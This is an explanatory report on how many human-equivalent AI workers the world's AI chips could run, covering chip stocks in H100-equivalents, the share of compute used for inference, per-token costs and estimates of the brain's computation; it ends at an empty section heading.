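# How many human-equivalent AI workers could the world's AI chips run?

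## What is being counted, and how is the calculation done?

A given stock of AI chips can run only so many copies of a model at once. To work out how many AI workers the world could run, researchers estimate how much computing power is available for running models, then divide it by the computing power needed for one worker's worth of activity. Published answers range from about a hundred thousand to several billion. Some of that spread comes from the choice of hardware (one company's chips or the whole world's, today's or those due by 2027). The rest comes from disagreement over how much computing power a worker needs, and from writers using "number of AI workers" for different quantities.

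Here, a human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI operation that does what one person does in the same working time, on tasks the AI can do at all. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 article from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and progress, says that its count is not the number of jobs OpenAI could fill, because people could still do many things that AI models could not do with any amount of computing power.

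### Why people ask

The supply of labour limits how fast an economy can grow. No country can double its population in a year, but some companies have doubled their chips in that time. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce would grow as fast as the chip stock, and Epoch AI reasons that the economy could then grow many times faster than today. How soon that would matter depends on how many AI workers the chips could run. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can). According to the essay, a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, but if AGI were so expensive that companies could run only a few, the world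 would look much as it did before.

Matching the human workforce in AI research would take far fewer AI workers. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of people behind current progress somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories have around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. A few hundred thousand AI workers able to do research would outnumber these people many times over, but research might not speed up in proportion. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress may be limited by our ability to divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine their results. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam draws a similar conclusion from the available experiments. He writes that more agents solve many problems faster,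 but the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly.

The count would also matter if AI stopped improving. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", in which a government pause, a war over Taiwan or a technical plateau keeps AI at about human level for some years. The size of the AI population would then largely determine how much AGI changed society, and an interruption in the chip supply would limit that population to roughly the number that existing chips could run.

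Estimates of AI workers are also used to compare countries. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, discusses the US lead in computing power under the heading "10x More AI Workers". ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* likewise says the American advantage lies in the capacity to deploy AI across the economy. The Washington think tank CSIS proposes computing power as the main measure of the rivalry, and its *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million. Comparing countries is easier than the other uses because, if both run similar models at similar efficiency, the computing power needed per worker cancels out, and the ratio of computing power is also the ratio of workers. Studying growth or the pace of research requires the absolute number, and so an estimate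 of the computing power each worker needs.

### The formula

In its general form the calculation is:

workers = chip stock × share used for inference × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ FLOP/s per worker

*Counting AGIs* gives a shorter version of the calculation: compute ÷ inference per AGI = AGI population. Everything before the division sign is the useful computing power available. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second.

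AI chips differ in performance, so researchers convert every type into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. RAND estimates, for example, that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of China's Ascend 910Cs. Researchers also have to specify whose chips they are counting. Epoch AI's article on digital workers covers only OpenAI, whereas Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses the hypothetical case of one open model running on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 in the world. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the total supply by FLOP/s.

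Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Training comes first and sets the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine what it does. The same chips can usually do either, so the share used for inference is a business decision and can change quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's inference share at about 44% in 2025, with the rest going to training and experiments. *Counting AGIs* assumes an even split and notes that a developer who stopped training would double the computing power available for inference.

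Peak FLOP/s is the speed of a chip with all its arithmetic units busy, and it depends on the precision of the numbers being processed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion) with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit ones. Two estimates of the same fleet's peak FLOP/s can therefore differ by a factor of two just because one uses the 16-bit figure and the other the 8-bit figure.

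Utilization is the share of that peak that a chip achieves in useful computation. It is low in inference, where Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30%. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), and at each step the chip's arithmetic units wait while the model's weights are fetched from memory. Operators serve many users in one batch so that they can share each fetch, but every user's text also takes up memory, which limits the size of the batch. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, points out that limited memory capacity can keep a chip below its peak arithmetic speed and its peak memory speed at the same time.

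A formula in FLOP/s accounts for memory limits only implicitly, through its utilization term. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, compares that growth in the capacity to serve AI agents with 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing power. An analyst who scaled up by FLOP/s alone and held utilization fixed would have underestimated capacity by a factor of almost 1.8 after one year.

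Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models in 2025, a figure that already accounts for the share of compute used for inference. It converts this into roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each H100-equivalent, about 12% of an H100's 8-bit peak.

Some writers estimate the computing power available to run a model from the computing power used to train it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reasoned that a developer with enough chips to train a model can use the same chips to run it. *Counting AGIs* reconstructs his calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4, dividing a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by its length of 115 days to get about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This method leaves out every chip that wasn't used in the training run, which makes the estimate too low. It also assumes the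 same utilization as in training, which is usually higher than inference achieves, and this pushes the estimate up.

### What one worker costs to run

A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce one token, because it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token (a design called a mixture of experts), and the rule then applies only to those active parameters. *Counting AGIs* assumes that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, with perhaps a tenth of them active, which reduces the compute per token from 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP to 3.5 × 10¹¹. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a sixfold range that doesn't include any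 uncertainty about what counts as a worker.

The FLOP/s required per worker equals the FLOP per token multiplied by the tokens per second that a worker needs. A model with 100 billion active parameters requires 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s to generate 10 tokens a second.

The 2-FLOP rule is an approximation. Relating each new token to a long preceding text takes extra operations, while text that the model has already processed takes much less computation the next time if the operator has kept the intermediate results (the KV cache) in memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, come from such cached prompts. Counting 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token in a provider's total will therefore overstate the computation, possibly by a lot.

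Researchers have estimated the denominator in three ways. Some estimate the FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a human brain does, and assume each AI worker needs that much. Others divide the number of tokens a model produces by the number of tokens equivalent to a person's work or stream of thought. A more recent approach uses memory instead of FLOP/s. It estimates how many agents (running copies of a model that pursue a task over many steps and use tools) fit in one chip's memory, then multiplies that by the number of chips.

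Counting tokens calls for one more allowance, since a model may need more words than a person to get to the same result. *Counting AGIs* handles this with a factor for capabilities per token. At 0.001, the model has to produce a thousand tokens where a person would need one. (The essay's formula multiplies the cost of an AGI by this factor. It should divide by it, as the essay's own table of token multipliers makes plain: a less capable model costs more per worker.)

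### One fleet, several headline numbers

This example uses a hypothetical fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Half of them run models at 10% utilization, which gives 5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. The model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the fleet produces 250 million tokens a second. Each running copy of the model produces 100 tokens a second. The example assumes that a person thinks at 10 tokens a second and that a token of the model's text is worth as much as a token of human thought.

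An engineer would probably put the number of workers at 2.5 million. This is the number of instances, or copies of the model running at one moment, each processing its own stream of tokens. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis counts this way in its AA-AgentPerf test, which measures how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting the service levels a commercial product needs.

But each of these instances works ten times as fast as a person, so multiplying the number of instances by their relative speed gives the number of human-speed equivalents. An instance can also run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time job takes 40, so it supplies the hours of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees. This count of full-time equivalents assumes human speed, though a writer can also multiply by relative speed.

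| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instances | 250 million tokens/s ÷ 100 tokens/s | 2.5 million |
| Full-time equivalents, hours only | 2.5 million × 4.2 | 10.5 million |
| Human-speed equivalents | 2.5 million × 10 | 25 million |
| Full-time equivalents, hours and speed | 2.5 million × 10 × 4.2 | 105 million |

The number of instances depends heavily on how the operator divides the output among copies. If the company slowed each copy to 20 tokens a second and kept the same total, it would have 12.5 million instances but still 25 million human-speed equivalents. (In practice the total would probably rise, because chips usually produce more overall when each user gets a slower stream.) For this reason, *Counting AGIs* divides total computing power by a human pace and does not multiply by speed afterwards.

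It is easy to count AI's longer working hours twice. Epoch AI, for example, divides the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a whole day by the tokens that a person gets through in an eight-hour day. The result already includes a factor of 3 for running 24 hours a day instead of eight. Multiplying it by 4.2, which covers both nights and weekends, would count the nights again, when only the weekends still need to be added.

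Published figures come in all of these units. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives copies and speed separately. It projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed at the end of 2027, which is 50 million human-speed equivalents. For the chips shipped through 2027, Epoch AI gives 33 to 171 million concurrent agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, convert the same fleet into the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They mention that agents can also work much faster than people, but their conversion leaves this out. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, counts "digital employees" who work 40 hours a week and produce 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second over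 160 working hours. The post estimates 6.8 million such employees worldwide. If a person produces 10 tokens a second, they would produce as much text as 68 million people.

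## How much AI hardware exists, and how much of it runs models?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined peak speed equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Probably only 12 to 16 million H100s' worth was installed and running by then, and much of that was used for something other than running language models. An estimate of AI workers based on chip sales therefore has to subtract the chips that aren't running, and then the running chips that developers don't use for inference.

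### The H100-equivalent

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, which counts in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds that rely on skipping zeros.)

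Amazon's Trainium2, for example, has a peak of 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.66 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported in February 2026 therefore equal about 920,000 H100e. Newer chips count for more than one H100e each. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

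| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 (a slower chip for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2.53 |

One GB200 counts for as much as 17 H20s, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million individual chips by late 2025, which is close to the number of H100-equivalents only by coincidence.

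Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now widely use them for both inference and training. This usually has little effect on the ratio between two chips' speeds, because most chips speed up by about the same factor at lower precision. But it matters when converting H100e back into FLOP/s, since 20 million H100e is about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8 bits and 2 × 10²² at 16 bits.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

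Chip designers don't regularly publish how many chips of each type they sell. For Nvidia, the largest of them, Epoch AI works backwards from revenue:

1. It starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports for "Compute", which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It assumes that 95% to 99% of this is hardware.
2. It divides the revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia said, for example, that its new Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue in early 2025.
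3. It divides the revenue for each type by a range of prices taken from press reports and analysts. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, the range is $25,000 to $32,000.
4. It converts the resulting number of chips into H100e.

At those prices, $10 billion of H100 revenue could mean anything from 313,000 to 400,000 chips.

One good check on the results comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's. The Blackwell comparison, where the model was about 15% too low, is the better test, because Epoch AI had raised the Hopper prices in its model partly to fit Huang's figures.

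Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more guesswork. Google designs its TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. About two thirds of that came from custom processors. Epoch AI subtracts what Meta spent and attributes $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin, which gives about $12,000 for the TPU v7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

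*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) at first badly overestimated Amazon's hardware. It inferred from the size of two data centres that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips, and settled on 2.5 million. Amazon then disclosed that the figure was 1.4 million. The correction removed about 700,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of the world total but a large part of Amazon's.

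For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The lower figure comes from the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely in China, and the higher one from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates have 90% intervals that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The world total is probably more certain, since Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of it and Epoch AI has the best evidence for Nvidia.

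### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which accompanied the first release of the sales data in January 2026, gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia had then reported revenue only through October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes the rest of 2025 and gives roughly 20 million.

Two different growth rates have been published. The older one is 3.3× a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. This rate measures growth in new sales, because the trend line was fitted to the computing power sold in each quarter, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch AI described it as growth in "total available computing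 capacity", which sounds like the stock, meaning all the chips sold so far.

The newer rate, from October 2026, also measures new sales. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure is higher because it includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. In Epoch AI's table, quarterly sales rose nearly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

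| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sales | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| New sales | 2023 | about 6× |
| New sales | since 2024 | about 2.5× |
| Stock, all designers | 2025 | about 3× |
| Stock, Nvidia only | since 2019 | 2.3× |

The number of workers depends on the stock of chips, which can grow faster than sales for a while after a boom because there are so few old chips relative to new ones. In 2025, for example, sales grew 2.7× and the stock tripled. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will fall towards 2.5× as well. Over two years, the stock would grow 6.3× at that rate and 10.9× at the older rate of 3.3× a year, so a forecast using the older rate would give 1.7 times as many AI workers.

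These rates suggest that the stock grew from 20 million H100e to roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which charts sales by designer, shows total sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at 2.5× a year, companies sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth in compute capacity at 2.6× a year. Multiplying the September 2025 stock of about 16 million by that rate gives nearly the same total.

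The 42 million figure is an extrapolation and could easily be off by several million. Sales tend to jump when a new generation of chips arrives. Broadcom's TPU shipments, for instance, doubled to 2 million H100e between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Epoch AI also sees signs that total sales growth has slowed further since 2024. The slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had no recorded revenue by July 2026.

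### Sold, running, retired or smuggled

A chip can't run any workers until it is installed and has power. Epoch AI counts chips at delivery, so it has to guess how many are waiting. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September 2025 were running at the end of that year, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running. Even a short delay leaves a lot of computing power idle because so much of the stock is new. On the rough figures for 2026, a one-quarter delay would leave about 33 million of the 42 million H100e running.

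Little direct evidence shows how long the delay is. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get hardware from delivery to paid use, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia sometimes records a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has it. Technical problems can add months, as they did in early 2025 when GB200 racks overheated. Electricity is another constraint. The 15 million H100e in the first release would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and a whole data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips.

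Retired chips matter much less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, and an AI chip probably lasts three to six years, so some of those it counts must already be gone. But the chips in its table for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped them all, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by 8%. Small omissions also lower the count: chips sold before 2022, Amazon's Trainium3 and the chips Meta designs for itself.

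Smuggling affects national totals far more than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. Most of these chips should already be in the world count, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to the first buyer. But an estimate of how many AI workers China could run will be much too low if it counts only legal imports and domestic production.

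### From the world to one developer

The companies that own the most chips often don't develop the leading models. Google owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100e. Epoch AI (2026) counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, including those that Anthropic rents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so an estimate of how many workers either could run has to start from the chips that company uses.

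In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of this kind for five developers. The figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover all the computing power each used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
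| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet resembles Nvidia's recent sales, with about 1.5 Hopper chips for each Blackwell. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, a Hopper chip draws 1,453 watts and supplies 1 H100e, while a Blackwell GB200 draws 2,090 watts and supplies 2.53. At that mix, each megawatt supports about 945 H100e, so 1.9 gigawatts supports about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model has a slightly lower median, partly because it includes a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers cooling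 and other overheads. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e.

The evidence for the other developers is mostly weaker. The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of each company's computing power goes to its AI laboratory, and it puts DeepMind's share of Google's chips between 32% and 67%.

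OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e. That is 22% of the world's running chips if 16 million H100e were running, and 30% if only 12 million were. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. These three developers, Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory together probably used less than half.

Other companies use the rest to run smaller or open language models, generate images and video, do research in biology and robotics, and choose which posts and advertisements people see. Recommendation systems may use about half of Meta's computing power. An estimate based on all the world's chips therefore assumes that their owners would give up these uses, some of them very profitable, to run AI workers.

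The share used by the leading developers is rising. OpenAI had 103,000 H100e of computing power at the end of 2023 and about 17 times as much two years later. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their fleets could grow only as fast as the world's.

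### Research, training and inference

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates show OpenAI using about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, close to Epoch AI's earlier figure of 44% for inference. In 2024, research and training took the larger share. Most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI's earlier work. At Anthropic, most spending on computing power in 2025 still went to research and training.

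The even split gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100e for inference in December 2025, nearly twice the 480,000 that Epoch AI used in its count of OpenAI's digital workers. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so two estimates for that year can differ this much just because they refer to different months.

The 870,000 also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could increase OpenAI's total computing power by up to about 25%. Because they are all used for inference, they could raise the computing power available to run OpenAI's models by as much as half, to about 1.3 million H100e.

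The split is much less certain for the world as a whole. If half of the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 did inference, 6 to 8 million H100e would be running models. But OpenAI's split is a poor guide to companies that train no large models and use nearly all their chips for inference. Much of the world's inference is also done by recommendation systems and image generators, which would not count as workers.

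## How many operations per second does the human brain perform?

Counting AI workers also requires an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run one. The oldest way to estimate this is to ask how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain, which already does a person's work. The most detailed answer is Carlsmith's (2020) report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

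These are judgements, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He warns that they weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### What the figure means

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software, because the brain itself doesn't perform floating-point operations. A task is defined by its inputs and outputs. For example, the input could be a description of a complex software problem, and the output could be code that solves it, produced within an hour. The computer can use any method to produce the output, and it doesn't need to be conscious.

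He compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and that number would be enough. But the old bridge may contain more steel than it needs, so a better design might take far fewer bricks. Similarly, a figure derived from the brain may be much higher than the minimum. It may also be much lower than the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology, which could include a lot of detail that doesn't affect the brain's abilities.

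Having the right software is a large assumption, because a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has no human abilities until someone writes or trains a program for it. Training also takes far more computation than running the trained program. For example, one image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, so his figures are for useful FLOP/s, not a chip's peak. Brain simulations can run short of memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

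Carlsmith considers four methods:

| Method | Starting point | Result, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | Cells and the signals between them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | A part of the brain whose job machines can roughly do | 10¹² to 10²⁰, from the retina |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most about 10²² |
| Communication | Signal traffic between neurons | About 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

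### Multiplying synapses by spikes

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

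The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to model these signals closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. A process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so the model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is the number of synapses, times the spikes each one receives per second, times the FLOP needed for each arriving spike.

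Most counts of synapses fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Several older estimates used a firing rate of about 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of how much energy spikes take. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body.

His low estimate is one FLOP per arriving spike, to add the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. His high estimate is 100. This covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for other complications.

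| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Arriving spikes per second, whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for all synapses | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Noise limits how finely the brain can distinguish one value from another. This weakens the common objection that the brain works with continuous, analogue quantities, which a digital computer can only approximate. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collects put the information in a synapse's strength at about 5 bits or less, and one puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

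In a more troubling version of the analogue objection, the brain's physics does some of its calculations directly. Two currents in an analogue circuit add when their wires meet, while a digital chip needs many transistors to do the same sum. The brain may easily do more complicated calculations in a similar way that would take a computer a great many operations to simulate. Carlsmith lists this among the reasons his range could be too low.

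Carlsmith's estimate is also lower because he counts only arriving spikes. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, typically 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Even at one FLOP per update, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering inefficiency, because in a simple model nothing changes at a synapse between spikes. If he is wrong, the bottom of his range rises by a factor of 10,000.

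### When does a neuron fire?

The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so this might seem a negligible addition. But a neuron model may need updating 1,000 times a second or more, while a synapse needs it only when a spike arrives, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The cost then depends on how much detail the model includes:

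| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, 13 FLOP per ms | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks using it for every neuron would be overkill, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree. Izhikevich claims that his model can reproduce the same kinds of firing with about a hundredth of the computation. Adding the computation for neurons to that for synapses therefore leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, to the nearest power of ten.

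All three models represent a neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, branching extensions that can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has 10 branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, so if each function takes 10 FLOP, the total can rise by a factor of 11 at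 most.

The argument works if the model recalculates every input at every time step, but as Carlsmith recognizes, it works much less well for an estimate based on arriving spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process at the low end. If 100 branches each need a calculation every millisecond, the compute required rises at least a hundredfold. Several of the experts he consulted thought a few branches per neuron would be enough, but he still thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to model firing.

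### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

The main evidence that dendrites take a lot of computation to simulate comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron, and trained artificial neural networks to predict how the model would respond.

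In the preprint, a network with seven layers of 128 channels each could do this. It predicted the cell's spikes to the millisecond, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond to incoming signals relatively slowly, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors.

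Carlsmith estimates that running the network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single neuron. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, the first layer performs 5.7 million multiplications and the other six layers perform 3.4 million in total, each paired with an addition. For 100 billion neurons, the network would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range.

That multiplication almost certainly overstates the computation the whole brain performs, even if the figure per cell is right. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and most of those are small cells with comparatively few synapses. The cerebral cortex has only 10 to 20 billion neurons. If each needed a network of this size, the cortex would require 2 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

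The estimate of operations per cell may also be too high. The researchers describe it as an upper limit, since a smaller network might do equally well, and they released their data so that others could look for one. They were also predicting the exact timing of every spike, which may be far more precision than the brain needs. And a system that takes a large network to predict can't necessarily do what the network can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one.

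On the other hand, the network was imitating a computer model of a neuron, and a living neuron may be more complicated. As a direct test, the researchers proposed teaching a single cortical neuron a task that this kind of network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out something important. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that the test would work.

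The study also offers some evidence that even a faithful copy of a neuron's behaviour can take far less computation than a simulation of its biology. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated.

### Learning, glia and other signals

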